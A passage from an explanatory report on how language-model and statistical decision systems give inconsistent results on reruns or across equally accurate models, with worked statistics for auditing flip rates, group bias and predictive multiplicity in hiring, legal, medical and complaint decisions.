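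*HackerRank open sourced its ATS* (Kinsky, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, reports more runs but on only one résumé, his own. Kinsky tested it with an open-source résumé scorer from HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers. The first score was 90. He deleted some leftover debugging lines, which had nothing to do with scoring, and got 74. He then ran the program 100 times at a temperature of 0.1 with its default model, a small one that runs on a laptop. The scores ranged from 66 to 99.

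With a cutoff of 85, Kinsky would fail 65% of the time, for a flip rate of about 46%. He repeated the test 50 times with a small Gemini model and got a narrower range of scores, from 48 to 64. With a cutoff of 60, he would fail 28% of the time, for a flip rate of about 41%. Halving the spread of the scores hardly lowered the flip rate because Kinsky, rather than HackerRank, chose both cutoffs and placed each one inside the range of scores.

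The category scores are more informative than the totals. Technical skills scored 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs with the default model, probably because the model only had to match a list. Scores for personal projects, which require judgement, varied widely. With the Gemini model, work experience scored 25 out of 25 in every run. Kinsky then submitted an old résumé listing a single internship, which also scored 25, so the score was consistent but didn't distinguish a beginner from an experienced engineer.

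HackerRank's chief technology officer, who posts on the forum Hacker News as sp2hari (2026), objected that the company doesn't use the tool to screen for its open roles and that its customers don't use it at all. He had built it to decide which of 50,000 to 60,000 internship applications to read first, using a top Gemini model instead of the default one. He said he expected the scores to vary, so he kept the cutoff as low as 10 or 20. Kinsky's résumé would have passed that cutoff in every run, but the variation in its scores could still have changed its place in the reading order.

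*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (March 2026) tested how newer and larger models rate interview answers. It used ten common questions, such as how the candidate handled a conflict, with one sample answer to each from a popular collection of interview advice. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated the answers on a five-level scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", for mid-level and senior engineering jobs at three companies. Each model rated the same answer 10 to 50 times, at temperature 0 or the lowest setting available.

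The rating never changed in 62% of the combinations of answer, job and model, but the models differed greatly. In GPT-5.4's most consistent session, each answer's rating stayed the same every time, and in its least consistent session this was true for 80% of answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was true for 50% of answers in the most consistent session and 10% in the least. Part of this gap may be because Haiku rated each answer 50 times and GPT-5.4 only 10, so Haiku's ratings had more chances to differ.

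The paper also reports each model's intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in its ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from reruns. A value of 1 means that reruns add no variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.16, and GPT-5.4 Pro highest, at 0.85. Three of the nine models reached 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, though two of them barely did.

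One number isn't enough to measure consistency. GPT-5.4 mini gave 60% to 80% of answers the same rating every time, but its intraclass correlation was only 0.34. Because it rated nearly all the answers alike, a few stray ratings made up much of the variation. Across all nine models, 77% of ratings were "Leaning Hire". A model that gave every candidate that rating would have a flip rate of zero.

The test used only one sample answer for each question, and none came from real candidates, so it can't show how often a rerun would change the result for an employer's actual applicants.

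### Split court decisions

Some legal cases are known to be close because the judges disagreed. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) started with 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which the judges had split two to one. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names so that the tested models would not recognise the case. It was told to make both sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. Three models then read each summary 20 times at temperature 0, reasoned step by step, and named the party that should win.

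Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a case as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 53 of the 500 cases (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 252 (50.4%).

This figure counts the cases whose winner ever changed, which is different from the chance that a second run would name a different winner. With 20 runs per case, that chance is between 10% and 53% for any case that changed. A case that split 19 to 1 has 19 differing pairs of runs out of 190, or 10%, and a case that split 10 to 10 has 100 out of 190, or 53%.

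| Model | Cases that ever changed | Possible range of the average flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4% to 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5% to 27% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of cases with stability just under 100%, which kept their averages below the top of the range.

The three models were mostly unstable on different cases. There were 24 cases that were unstable for all three, compared with about 11.5 expected if instability were independent across models, but the correlations between the models' stabilities were weak, from 0.12 to 0.18. A set of close cases found with one model is therefore a poor test of another, so an auditor has to repeat the pilot when the model changes.

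The steadiest model was no better at predicting how the court ruled. Claude agreed with the court 52.9% of the time, GPT-4o 53.9% and Gemini 46.4%. Scores near 50% are unsurprising because the questions had divided experienced judges. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound.

These cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages don't apply to legal work in general. The three models date from 2024. A smaller test on 50 of the cases included o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature was fixed at 1. o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

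### Tests on text

Language models also grade other models' writing, and researchers have rerun these gradings far more often than decisions about people. The reruns don't involve applicants or claimants, but they still help show how variation is spread across cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models judge the same texts in three separate runs. In one task, the models answered yes or no to whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Agreement between runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the models picked the better of two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most reliable of the three, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

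They also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in alpha, as expected for a measure based on pairs of runs. The share of conversations with unanimous judgments would have kept falling as runs were added.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used more runs on fewer items. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" to mean the share of runs that differ from the majority, which is 1 minus stability. It averaged 13.6%, from which Yagubyan concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. The real figure must be higher, because the first run may be in the minority. Without the results for each question, it can only be narrowed to between 14% and 24%.

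The results also varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. The median question had a minority share of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and about three in ten questions had the same outcome in all 50 runs. But for each model, eight of the 29 questions had a minority share above 20%. One reached 56%, which is possible only because the models could also declare a tie.

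Yagubyan's design raises the measured variation in two ways. It uses pairs of answers that are close in quality, as a stress test. It also shuffles their order between runs, so the input is not quite identical and any preference for the answer in first place counts as random variation. At temperature 0, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

In Ayyagari's larger test at temperature 0, the flips were also concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten chatbots' answers to 500 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers, in ten runs. The flip rate was 4.9% over all 5,000 comparisons but about 40% among those where the verdict ever changed between runs, which implies that the verdict changed in roughly one comparison in eight.

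### Steady totals and changing individuals

Individual verdicts flipped between runs in Ayyagari's test, but the ranking of the chatbots hardly changed. The top three, the top five and every other top group had the same members in all ten runs, and no chatbot went from beating the reference answers to losing to them. A few adjacent chatbots in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

Flips in opposite directions cancel, so the total number of people accepted stays about the same. If the system accepts 500 of the 1,000 applicants on average, then of the 141 who get a different outcome on the second run, about 70 go from yes to no and about 70 from no to yes.

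How far the total moves is easy to work out if each applicant's run is independent of the others'. One applicant's outcome changes the total by +1, −1 or 0 between the two runs. The average change is zero, and its variance is the probability of a change in either direction, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the flip rate. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the change in the total is the sum of all the flip rates, 141. The typical change is its square root:

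√141 ≈ 12.

If a model assesses the same 1,000 applicants twice, the number of acceptances might go from 500 to 512, just over one percentage point, while 141 people receive a different answer. In larger groups, the total changes even less relative to the number of people affected. With 100,000 similar applicants, about 14,100 outcomes would change, but the number of acceptances would typically move by 119, or about 0.1% of applicants.

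In Ayyagari's test, each chatbot took part in 500 comparisons, and about 25 of the results would change on a rerun. By the same calculation, its number of wins would typically change by about five, or one percentage point. That is enough to reorder chatbots of similar quality, though not those that differ clearly, and less consistent judging models cause such reordering more often. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 did the judging, about half of all pairs of runs put different chatbots in the top three or top five.

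An employer who checks only the monthly acceptance rate, or a regulator who receives only totals, will therefore see almost nothing of the variation that affected Reyes. They would notice a cause that pushes many cases the same way, such as the coarser number format that made one model in Zhang and Chu's test select more people. The applicants' changes then aren't independent, so the flips don't cancel and the square root no longer applies.

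## Separating random variation from bias against groups

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the system that judged Dana Reyes treats women worse than men. Running a batch of files once and comparing the selection rates for women and men is not enough, because chance can create a gap in a single run and equal rates can hide a serious difference.

Take 100 women and 100 men who all have an acceptance probability of 0.5. Each outcome has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, so a group's selection rate has a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The variances of the two groups add up, and the standard error of the gap between them is

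√(0.0025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.07.

A gap of 7 percentage points is therefore unsurprising, even though the system treats everyone alike. About 11% of runs would fail the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the women's *p* were 0.4, about 9% of runs would still select women at the same rate as men or a higher one.

Now suppose that half the men have a *p* of 1, the other half have a *p* of 0, and every woman has a *p* of 0.5. Both groups have an average selection rate of 50%, so an audit of selection rates would show no difference between them. However, the women's outcomes depend on chance rather than on their files, so about half of them would change on a rerun, while none of the men's would.

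Repeated runs help with both problems. Running every file 20 times reduces the standard error in the first example from 7 points to 1.6, and lets the auditor in the second example see that only the women's outcomes vary.

### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so auditors often send the same file twice, changing only the name, and count how often the answer changes. Some of those answers would have changed even if the name had stayed the same, and Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked out how many in *Instability Floors*.

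Let *p* be the acceptance probability under one name and *q* under the other. The reasoning behind the flip rate also gives the probability that these two answers differ, which separates into two parts:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

Half of the part in square brackets is the average of the two flip rates. Bias adds only the square of the difference between the two values of *p*. If a different name lowers Reyes's *p* from 0.58 to 0.45, the average flip rate is 49.1% and the bias adds 1.7 percentage points. An auditor who counted changed answers would hardly notice a bias that lowers Reyes's *p* by 13 percentage points.

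The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 31.9% of pairs, the original name gets a yes and the other a no, and in 18.9% the reverse happens. The difference between these figures is the 13 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decisions differ and checks whether they split evenly between the two directions. It can detect a bias across many files with one run per name, but it can miss biases that go in opposite directions in different files.

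They also measured how much a model's decisions vary when nothing changes. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a model listed as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, but the figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. A single overall rate would be the wrong baseline for either decision. In an earlier pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which sounds alarming until one learns that sending the same description twice changed 5 of 24. (The pilot had only four cases and a wording slip in some prompts, so it is no evidence about bias either way.)

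Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, made the same comparison with 17 models that assessed patients in pain. In the median comparison, changing the patient's race or sex changed the answer 0.5 percentage points more often than a rerun did. They also tested whether the changes consistently favored one group, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out gaps of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings from 0 to 10, but they could not rule out gaps of up to 16 percentage points in how often the models offered opioids.

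### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured both group bias and individual instability in one audit. The audit used complaints about banks and other financial firms from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. For each complaint, a system chose no action, a correction without payment, or a payment. Complainants rarely state their age or education, but their writing may hint at both, so a system could favour some groups without seeing a name.

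Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to change the style and keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites. A third system, Jev, scored both sets by giving a probability for each remedy rather than writing text.

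With so many styles and systems, an analyst could easily find some gap by chance. To guard against this, Priest explored the data on 2,000 complaints, then publicly registered the main predictions and the analysis. Only then did Priest have the models rewrite another 1,000 complaints and run the analysis on them, once.

Priest also measured how much Jev's probabilities changed for reasons unrelated to the writer's group. When Jev scored the same text twice, an average of 2.1 percentage points of probability moved from one remedy to another. Reversing the order of the options moved 5.8 points. Two rewrites in the same style, one by each model, differed by 9.1 points, and two rewrites in different styles differed by 9.2. Without the same-style comparison, an auditor could have attributed the whole 9.2 points to the writer's apparent age or class.

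There was still a real group effect, with styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people receiving slightly more generous remedies. Of 12 predictions about the direction of the effects, 9 were correct. Whether the writer seemed to live in a city or the country made no detectable difference. On the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in the share receiving money was GPT-4o-mini's education gap, at 0.47 percentage points. Since GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, the less educated style received it about 5% less often in relative terms.

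Individual decisions varied much more:

| System | Two versions of a complaint disagree about money | Complaints whose 36 versions do not all agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The 3.8% looks low partly because few complaints receive money. In half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version gets money and the second does not. Dividing this by the 8.6% of versions that get money gives 22%. So if GPT-4o-mini awarded a complainant money, there was about a one-in-five chance that it would have awarded none had the same complaint been written in another of the 36 styles.

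These flip rates can reflect wording as well as random variation, because the wording changed between the two decisions. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) show how to separate the two effects. When they asked eight models about stereotypes, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests. In the closest check to a pure rerun of the complaints, GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again within days and chose the same remedy 97.2% of the time.

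The rewrites also sometimes changed the facts. When Priest had two other models compare a sample with the originals, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. They seldom flagged the same ones. After Priest removed every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's versions still disagreed 94% as often as before, so altered facts probably explain little of its instability. For Jev, the estimate was 92%, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a reduction of almost half.

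A system that ignored the complaints entirely would also show no group gaps. To check for this, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints in two ways, adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss or making the problem the customer's own fault. The difference in remedies between these versions was 49 times GPT-4o-mini's largest gap between styles, 75 times Jev's and 387 times GPT-5-mini's. (The edits also changed how confident and well argued some complaints sounded, so facts may not account for all of this.)

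The small gaps may not hold for newer systems or for real people. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between older and newer generations. The 36 styles are also a language model's imitations of how groups write, and Priest did not test race, gender or dialect.

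### Splitting up the variation

Priest also estimated how much of the variation in Jev's scores came from each source. The method, a variance decomposition, is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose one complaint exists in four versions, and Jev gives these probabilities of a payment:

| | Young style | Old style | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten by model A | 28% | 42% | 35% |
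| Rewritten by model B | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Average | 27% | 33% | 30% |

The averages for the two rewriting models are each 5 points from the overall average of 30%, and the averages for the two styles are each 3 points from it. If these effects simply added, the old version by model A would score 30 + 5 + 3 = 38%. Its actual score is 42%, which is 4 points higher, and the other three cells also differ by 4 points from the scores predicted this way. Squaring 5, 3 and 4 gives 25, 9 and 16, which add up to 50. So the choice of rewriting model accounts for 50% of the variation, style for 18%, and the particular combination of the two for 32%.

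Priest's calculation uses 36 styles, two rewriting models and six orders of the options, or 432 scores for each complaint. It also subtracts the amount that leftover variation would add to the style averages by chance. For the probability of a payment, the shares were:

| Source | Share of variation within a complaint |
| --- | --- |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The particular rewrite | 39% |
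| Order of the options and rerun noise | 12% |
| Writing style, with the same effect in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |

Style accounted for 1.6% of the variation in Jev's scores, which does not mean that it affected 1.6% of complainants. Most of this 1.6% was not a general preference for one group. Style effects that were the same for every complaint accounted for only 0.04% of the variation, and most of the rest of the 1.6% came from styles that helped some complaints and hurt others.

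The 39% might also include some group effects, because a style could matter only in one model's rewrites. Priest could not separate such an effect from ordinary differences in wording, since each model produced only one rewrite per style. The decomposition was not preregistered, and it covers only Jev because the other two systems returned a single remedy without probabilities.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

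GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness. Priest therefore tested style standardisation on 500 complaints in all 36 styles. A model rewrote every complaint in plain, polite English and in chronological order before the system made its decision.

Rewriting the complaints shrank GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, and the system still responded to changed facts almost exactly as much as before. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions. For Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps. Complaints written in older and college-educated styles had received slightly more generous remedies before rewriting, and received slightly less generous ones afterward, by nearly the same margin.

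Individual decisions did not become detectably steadier in either system. On a scale where no action is 0 and money is 2, the average difference between two versions of a complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. This is probably because the standard version is itself a rewrite, and its exact wording can tip a close case just as the original's could.

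Priest also put each complaint into three standard styles and took the majority decision. Disagreement about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost. Standardisation also makes complaints less emotional, which is a drawback because distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends keeping the original text for the record and for any human who reviews the case.

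### When one group's outcomes vary more

Women have reason to complain if their outcomes depend on luck while men's depend on their files, even when selection rates are equal. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the qualified men are the ones with a *p* of 1. Qualified men then always get an interview, but qualified women get one only half the time. The selection rates are still equal because unqualified women also get interviews half the time and unqualified men never do.

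Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, found differences of this kind in medical advice. They gave four models, including GPT-4, patients' messages in their original form and with added typos, extra spaces or more colourful language. To allow for random variation, they compared the resulting changes in advice with the changes from resampling answers to the original messages. Advice on whether to see a clinician changed more for women under most alterations. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home varied more for men, even with the original messages. Yet after the alterations, the models more often wrongly advised women than men to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the direction of the changes matters as well as their number.

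The evidence elsewhere is thin. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) reports that one small model's income predictions were most sensitive to rephrasing for Black women. Priest found little sign that Jev's uncertainty differed between writing styles. (Groups can also differ in how often separate models disagree about their members.)

Bias can cause a difference in flip rates between groups. If a name lowers a strong applicant's acceptance probability *p* from 0.95 to 0.75, the flip rate rises from 9.5% to 37.5%. If it lowers a weaker applicant's *p* from 0.30 to 0.05, the flip rate falls from 42% to 9.5%. In the second case, decisions about the group harmed by the bias look more consistent because the system rejects its members more reliably. An auditor therefore needs each group's acceptance probabilities as well as its flip rate.

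### Designing the audit

The auditor can take the files used to measure flip rates and make versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name. Each group needs several names, because a gap may come from one particular name. In Young and Matthews's test, one of the models, a small one from Google, rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men when only names signalled identity. Nearly all of the gap came from comparisons with one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it almost vanished in comparisons with the other, Todd Walsh.

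Some versions should contain changes that have nothing to do with groups, such as a typo or another name from the same group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such changes sometimes disturbed the ranking of résumés as much as a change of race or gender did. If the system ranks applicants side by side, the auditor should also rotate their order. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models and found that being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest group effect on rankings, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure that position mattered more. None of the paper's 36 planned group comparisons was significant, but its margins of error did not account for variation between runs.

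Every version then goes through the system many times. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the groups' runs in random order, so that an update by the supplier can't affect one group more than another. They also warn against auditing at temperature 0 if the employer's system samples. A name that lowers *p* from 0.52 to 0.48 has little effect under sampling, but at temperature 0 it changes a certain yes to a certain no if greedy decoding follows the more likely outcome.

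Twenty runs under each name are plenty for estimating the average gap across 100 files, but proving bias against one person takes far more runs of that person's file. Even with 100 runs of Reyes's file under each name, the standard error of the gap is 7 percentage points, so a true difference of 13 points would usually be hard to distinguish from chance.

The auditor should report the gap in average acceptance probability between groups, with its direction and margin of error, and separately report each group's flip rate and the difference between the two rates. Comparing flip rates also requires a large enough sample. With 100 people per group and two runs each, even rates of 14% and 24% are less than two standard errors apart. The auditor should also report how strongly the system responds to real qualifications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based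 Resume Screening*, tested this by adding or removing qualifications mentioned in the job advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified of two applicants 96% of the time.

Some audit tools still rely on a single trial. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents an automated audit for hiring software and warns that the audit needs repeated trials before anyone relies on its results, including for legal purposes. Extra runs can be cheap. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercially hosted models, though longer files and more expensive models would raise the cost.

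## Checking whether an equally accurate model would decide otherwise

Suppose the employer switches to a language model that rejects Dana Reyes in every one of a thousand runs. Reyes's flip rate is zero, and an auditor who changes the name on the résumé finds no bias. But the employer had also tried another model, which judged past applicants correctly just as often and accepts Reyes every time. The employer chose the model that rejects Reyes because it came first alphabetically. The rejection is consistent but arbitrary, in the sense that it lacks a good reason, because alphabetical order has nothing to do with Reyes or the job.

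The disagreement between these two equally accurate models is an example of predictive multiplicity. Most research on it concerns small statistical models that predict outcomes such as loan default from a table of facts about a person. These models don't sample words, so rerunning one on the same facts always gives the same answer, and any disagreement comes from which model someone trained and chose.

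### Four equally good rules

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an abstract example that is easy to retell as hiring. An employer has records of 100 past employees. Those with either long management experience or recent technical experience did well. Those with neither did badly, and those with both got bored and left. The employer wants a simple rule that adds or subtracts points for each kind of experience and compares the total with a cutoff. No such rule fits all four groups, and the best ones are right about 75 employees:

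| Experience (25 employees each) | Did well? | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Technical only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Management only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Any two of these rules disagree about 50 of the 100 people, and accuracy gives the employer no reason to prefer one.

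Marx and colleagues measure such disagreement by comparing the model in use with every competing model whose error rate is at most slightly higher. (They allow a small difference because a model that does slightly worse on past records may do better on new people.) Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of outcomes that a single swap could change. If *h*₀ is the model in use, *h* is a competing model and there are *n* people,

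ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ [*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)],

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)],

where the square bracket is 1 if the two models differ about person *i* and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, but discrepancy has to use the same one for everybody, so it can never be larger. If the employer uses Rule A, ambiguity is 100%, because every group would get a different outcome from at least one other rule. Discrepancy is 50%.

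### Predicting rearrest

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight sets of American criminal justice records, allowing competing models an error rate up to one percentage point higher. One set came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. On that set's 5,380 records of rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

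When the models predicted rearrest for a violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

A later study, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022), found a different racial pattern. It used models that estimate a probability, and counted a person as affected if some competing model moved the estimate by at least 20 percentage points. For rearrest, 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans were affected. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but an auditor can't assume that the group most affected in one system will be the most affected in another. In tests on artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more ambiguity in a small group whose pattern differed from the majority's.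 A model's overall accuracy depends little on how it treats such a group, so models that treat the group differently can be almost equally accurate.

Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If two yes-or-no models differ about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. This gives

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the model in use) + tolerance.

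The best model on the COMPAS records was wrong about a third of the time, so the limit on disagreement is roughly 66%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the limit would be 11%. Models can therefore disagree most where outcomes are hard to predict, as people's futures usually are.

Finding these maximums takes a systematic search. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models with varied settings and looked for disagreement among them, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. This kind of search can detect multiplicity, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

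Ambiguity can also overstate how many people's outcomes depend on the choice of model. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that it is often trivial to build a model that behaves like the original except towards one person. For example, the rule "decide as before, but reject Dana Reyes" would be almost exactly as accurate as the original. If such rules counted, nearly everyone's outcome would be ambiguous, so the measure is informative only when it compares models that somebody might sensibly deploy.

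### Retraining on slightly different records

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, avoid the problem by comparing models from one ordinary training procedure. They measure self-consistency, the probability that two models trained this way on different samples of records give the same result for a person.

They usually have only one set of records, so they imitate new samples by drawing from it at random with replacement. Some records appear several times in a draw and others not at all. They make 101 such draws, train a model on each, and apply all 101 models to people whom they kept out of the training. If *a* models accept a person and *r* reject them, the estimate is

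self-consistency = 1 − 2*ar* / [(*a* + *r*)(*a* + *r* − 1)].

Self-consistency is 1 minus the corrected flip rate for repeated runs, with models in place of runs. If 60 models accept a person and 41 reject them, that person's self-consistency is 0.51, close to the minimum.

Cooper and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the COMPAS records. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority on each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly. The pattern was nearly the same for each racial group. On an older benchmark that predicts income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but the models disagreed more about men than about women.

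Past outcomes also depend partly on chance. An employee who had an 80% chance of doing well may have done badly, and the employer can't repeat that person's career to check. To estimate how this affects predictions, George and colleagues train a model, redraw every past outcome at random using the model's own probabilities, retrain, and record how much each person's prediction changes. Predictions tend to change most for people whose chances are near 50% and for those with few similar people in the records. The estimate depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect the real uncertainty. If the model gave every past outcome a probability of 0 or 1, each redraw would produce the same outcomes, and the estimated variation would be zero.

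Fairness research often tests only one model or a handful. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained by the same procedure could have radically different error rates for the same group, so an apparent bias, or the apparent success of a technique for removing it, could be an accident of training. When they averaged over many models, the gaps between groups' error rates were small on almost every benchmark, even without any fairness technique. On COMPAS, among people who did not reoffend, simple models wrongly predicted reoffending for 14.7% of non-white people and 12.6% of white people. The gaps were also small on more than 800,000 mortgage applications from New York and Texas.

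A small average gap does not show that a system already in use is fair, because an employer deploys one model, and that model's gap may be far from the average. Calculating error rates also means treating the recorded outcomes as correct, though past discrimination may have shaped them.

### An ensemble that declines to decide

Taking the majority vote of the 101 models makes the outcome less dependent on chance in training, but a person who loses by 51 votes to 50 has still been unlucky. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the ensemble give the majority's answer only if the person's self-consistency reaches a chosen level, and otherwise give no answer. They used a level of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

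On the income benchmark, single models were wrong 17% of the time on average. The ensemble was wrong for 8% of the people it decided on, and would have been wrong for close to 40% of those it declined to decide on. So it mostly withheld decisions that would have been unreliable.

This ensemble would leave almost half the people in the COMPAS data without a decision. Cooper and colleagues also tried an ensemble in which each voter is itself the majority of many models. Its voters disagree less, so it leaves fewer people without a decision, but on the income benchmark it was wrong in 14% of the cases it decided. The simpler ensemble also left men without a decision more often than women. Cooper and colleagues argue that this may be better than giving one group more arbitrary decisions, though someone still has to decide the remaining cases by another method. Neither ensemble catches a mistake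 that all the models share.

### Reruns compared with changes of model

When an employer is choosing among several language models, decisions can vary between runs of the same model as well as between models. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, separates these two sources of variation.

Suppose the employer picks a model at random and runs a file once. Let *p*ₘ be the applicant's acceptance probability under model *m*, and let *p̄* be the average over the models. Then

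*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + variance of *p*ₘ.

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) is the variance within models, which reruns reveal. The variance of *p*ₘ is the variance between models, which no number of reruns of one model can reveal. Two applicants with the same total can be in very different positions:

| *p* under the two models | Total variance | Within models | Between models |
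| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.006 |

With values of 0.9 and 0.1, each model looks fairly steady, because two of its runs agree 82% of the time. But a run of one model agrees with a run of the other only 18% of the time, and 64% of the variance lies between the models. With values of 0.58 and 0.42, nearly all the variance lies within the models. If Reyes's file had this second pair of values, rerunning it would matter far more than changing the model.

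To estimate the split, an auditor runs each file many times through each model. Too few runs make the models look more different than they are. With five runs each, two models that both have a *p* of 0.5 will typically show acceptance rates about 30 percentage points apart by chance. The auditor therefore has to subtract the variance expected by chance from the variance between models.

Rerunning a model is only partly analogous to retraining it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines multiplicity as differences among models that are all good enough to deploy, whereas a rerun uses only one model. Priest likewise distinguishes earlier studies of variation across models from the audit of complaints, which measured variation in fixed systems.

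Language models from different suppliers may also differ in accuracy. If one of them rejects Reyes because it often misreads résumés, the disagreement reflects error rather than multiplicity. To rule this out, the employer needs many cases with known outcomes, but it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 500 test cases. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 100, and the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.2/500), or 2 percentage points. With a test of this size, the employer could easily miss a true difference of 3 points.

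Similar accuracy and similar steadiness can also hide differences between individuals, since in the appeals-court test the models wavered mostly on different cases.

### How severe the disagreement is in practice

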